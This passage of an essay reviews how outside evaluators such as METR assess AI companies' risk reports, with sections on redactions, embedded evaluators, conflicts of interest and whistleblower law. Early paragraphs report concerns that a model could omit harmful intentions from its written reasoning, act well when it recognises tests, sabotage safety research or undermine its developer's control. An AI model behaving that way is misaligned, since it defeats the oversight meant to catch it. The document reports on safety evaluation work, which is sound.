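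Two of the significant issues concerned how much Anthropic could learn from watching and testing Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the model could not reliably hide harmful intentions during complex tasks, partly because it would need to reason about them in writing, where staff could see them. METR thought a model might learn to leave such intentions out of its written reasoning, especially if training had discouraged it from mentioning them. METR also thought Anthropic had overstated its ability to rule out that the model behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests.

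The third significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting the data used to train later models. METR still considered the overall risk low, because earlier models had given little cause for alarm and Opus 4 had limited abilities.

The review also uncovered a mistake. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised the report and acknowledged internal miscommunications that "became clear only in response to questions from METR". Anthropic had already begun to reduce this kind of pressure in newer models,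 and it credits METR with speeding up some of the changes.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, so criticism before publication evidently improved the report. Readers see only the objections that remained, but Anthropic let METR disclose the original number, so readers can at least tell that reaching agreement took some work.

Other checks were weaker. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to its list, to see whether their answers would match. It completed only one interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle on the report or its supporting documents. Anthropic said it had received no reports of breaches related to sabotage risk, though a lack of reports proves little.

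In Anthropic's brief reply to its reviewers, Bowman and colleagues wrote that they largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and that more discussion could have settled some of the differences. They listed some possible improvements in an appendix and published without waiting for consensus. This was better than delaying the report, but readers cannot tell which of METR's three significant issues Anthropic rejected or why.

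The pilot was also an easy test, because nobody thought the risk was high, the model was already on the market, and the reviewers accepted the main conclusion. The pilot therefore does not show what a company would do if METR labelled an issue "critical" a week before a release.

### The reports of 2026

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. This time the company's policy required the assessment, although Anthropic planned to publish it shortly after the launch instead of before. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, while disputing part of the argument. METR reviewed both the 11 February version and a 3 March revision, then published both reviews with an appendix on the differences. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions and shared a draft of the internal review and five passages missing from the public report (METR, 2026).

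A sharper disagreement followed in May over Anthropic's February Risk Report, in which the company had argued that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that this conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. If one employee in ten held a particular view, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged later.

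METR's review served a similar purpose to a concurring opinion, in which a judge supports a ruling but rejects its reasoning. An official who heard only that METR "agreed" would not learn that it found the company's own case inadequate. This matters for the next model, because later evidence may not be as reassuring.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Because the estimate was not numerical, outsiders could tell that it had risen but not by how much.

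METR has also written its own assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR first sent each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR said that, except where noted, the companies had not removed anything else important to its conclusions. An evaluator that writes the assessment can choose the main conclusion instead of only responding to a company's, but it still depends on the companies for access and for permission to publish the evidence.

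OpenAI more often commissions outside tests of a model and reports the results alongside its own. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it named the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the outside testers of its models. Their tests supplement OpenAI's own tests under its framework, so the evaluators can contest a result but have no say in the company's overall judgment. They may also have little time to find problems. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* describes METR's complaint that its tests of the o3 model were more rushed than earlier ones.

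### What may outside evaluators publish?

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let evaluators work inside their offices. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised them access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had then made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

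| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad access, similar to an employee's | A scope that each assessor agrees with OpenAI |
| Can the company veto a report? | No | No, the assessors publish independently |
| Can it remove information? | Yes | Yes, if the information is confidential |
| Can it affect timing? | It checks drafts for information to redact | It can also request a delay |
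| Payment | METR accepts none | METR accepts none |

Anthropic now has no veto, which is an improvement on the 2025 pilot. In the pilot, METR had to submit its review to Anthropic under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic changed nothing, but METR had only an informal understanding that the company would check for confidential information and not change the conclusions. The newer terms do not cover Anthropic's other evaluators, who have less access and more limited rights to publish.

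OpenAI's terms give it more influence over which subjects evaluators study. Transluce, a research organisation that examines how AI systems behave, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests, which check models for problems such as deception. Transluce will judge how well the tests capture what the models do, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will study whether models undermine OpenAI's control over them. Both scopes are sensible, but an evaluator who notices a different problem may lack the time or access to pursue it.

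Apollo Research negotiated a partial remedy that it calls "meta-transparency," the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. An evaluator with this right can tell readers what it could not examine, so they do not assume it looked there and found no problems.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot with the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement does not meet the pledge, and hopes it will lead to something broader. The pilot, which OpenAI undertook voluntarily, offers more access than most evaluators had a year earlier but less than Altman announced.

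A company can also hide most of the reasons for a disagreement without hiding the conclusion. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders with access might have drawn different conclusions from it.

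A company can word a public statement in a way that conceals its own uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was compatible with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell from it whether that estimate was close to two or as low as 1.2.

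Brinsa also attributes METR's main finding on the speed-up to "most" of the staff who worked on the assessment, so readers can tell that the evaluators were not unanimous. Most AI companies disclose less than this about disagreement among their own staff.

### Secrecy, speed and independence

Companies have good reasons to withhold some evidence. Anthropic argues that publishing everything could help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive facts about its computing power and training methods. In 2025, METR checked the redactions in the sabotage report against four criteria: their scope, the company's stated reasons, the balance between secrecy and the public interest, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions justified on balance, and persuaded Anthropic to add a short description of some of what it had removed.

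The redactions of November 2026 are harder to assess. Anthropic said they removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Removing it could protect the public, if faster progress is dangerous, but it also protects the company's lead, and outsiders cannot tell which reason decided a particular redaction. Brinsa objects that the public received the verdict without the evidence. His criticism is fair, although METR's table did show readers where evidence was missing. A second organisation with access to the unredacted material could test METR's interpretation without making it public.

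Speed is another reason for limits, because a company that waited six months for every assessment would fall behind its rivals. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual practice of testing a finished model shortly before release starts too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before the public can use it, and that the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. Evaluators who arrive during development can raise an objection while it is still easy to act on. But they need time to publish before the release, and a company that can request a delay in publication could use it to keep a criticism out of the news until the model is on sale.

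Some critics doubt that evaluators are independent enough to disagree when it matters. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close ties to Anthropic and no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Embedded evaluators also lack the legal powers of the supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Amodei had compared them.

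METR found an error that Anthropic had missed and published serious doubts about the company's reasoning, which partly answers this criticism. But that record doesn't show what METR would do if it risked losing access over a harsh verdict. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for these assessments. However, METR could not do them without the model access and free usage that companies provide.

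Other evaluators have a more direct conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the team doing the work may still want the contract renewed.

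Evaluators need skill as well as access and independence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, on the importance of expertise and repeatable tests. If a second team can repeat a disputed test, readers do not have to rely on either the company's word or the evaluator's.

### Legal protection for staff and evaluators

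Until recently, employees who wanted to warn the public had little legal protection. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they mainly cover illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to create an anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. A few weeks earlier, journalists had revealed that OpenAI made departing staff sign such agreements or risk losing their shares. The company then released former employees from them.

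California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned some of these requests into law. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks when they report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. An incident counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to their directors every quarter.

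The tenth expert's estimate would probably qualify if the expert had reasonable grounds for it, since a 30% chance of a million deaths is far above this level. These provisions might not protect a colleague who believed only that the assessment relied on a weak survey. They also would not protect a software engineer whose job had nothing to do with safety, or an evaluator who worked for METR, although other employment laws might.

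SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model, and to explain how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and security information, but must keep the full text for five years and describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. The law does not require them to publish the evaluators' conclusions or any dissent among their own staff.

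Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and their staff as well as employees, so it could include some outside evaluators. A confidentiality agreement cannot stop them from making a report that they reasonably believe is necessary to reveal a breach. They can go directly to the authorities, but the directive protects going to the press only in narrower circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. It is uncertain how far the directive helps someone working in San Francisco.

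The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, comes closer to addressing ordinary disagreement. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to foster a culture in which staff can challenge decisions about the most serious risks, and not to retaliate against those who share concerns with the authorities. For their riskiest models, they must normally commission independent evaluations and include any available evaluators' reports in their submissions to the EU's AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows. An evaluator's dissent can therefore reach the regulator even if the company's public summary omits it. An employee's dissent reaches the regulator only if the employee reports it or the company chooses to include it.
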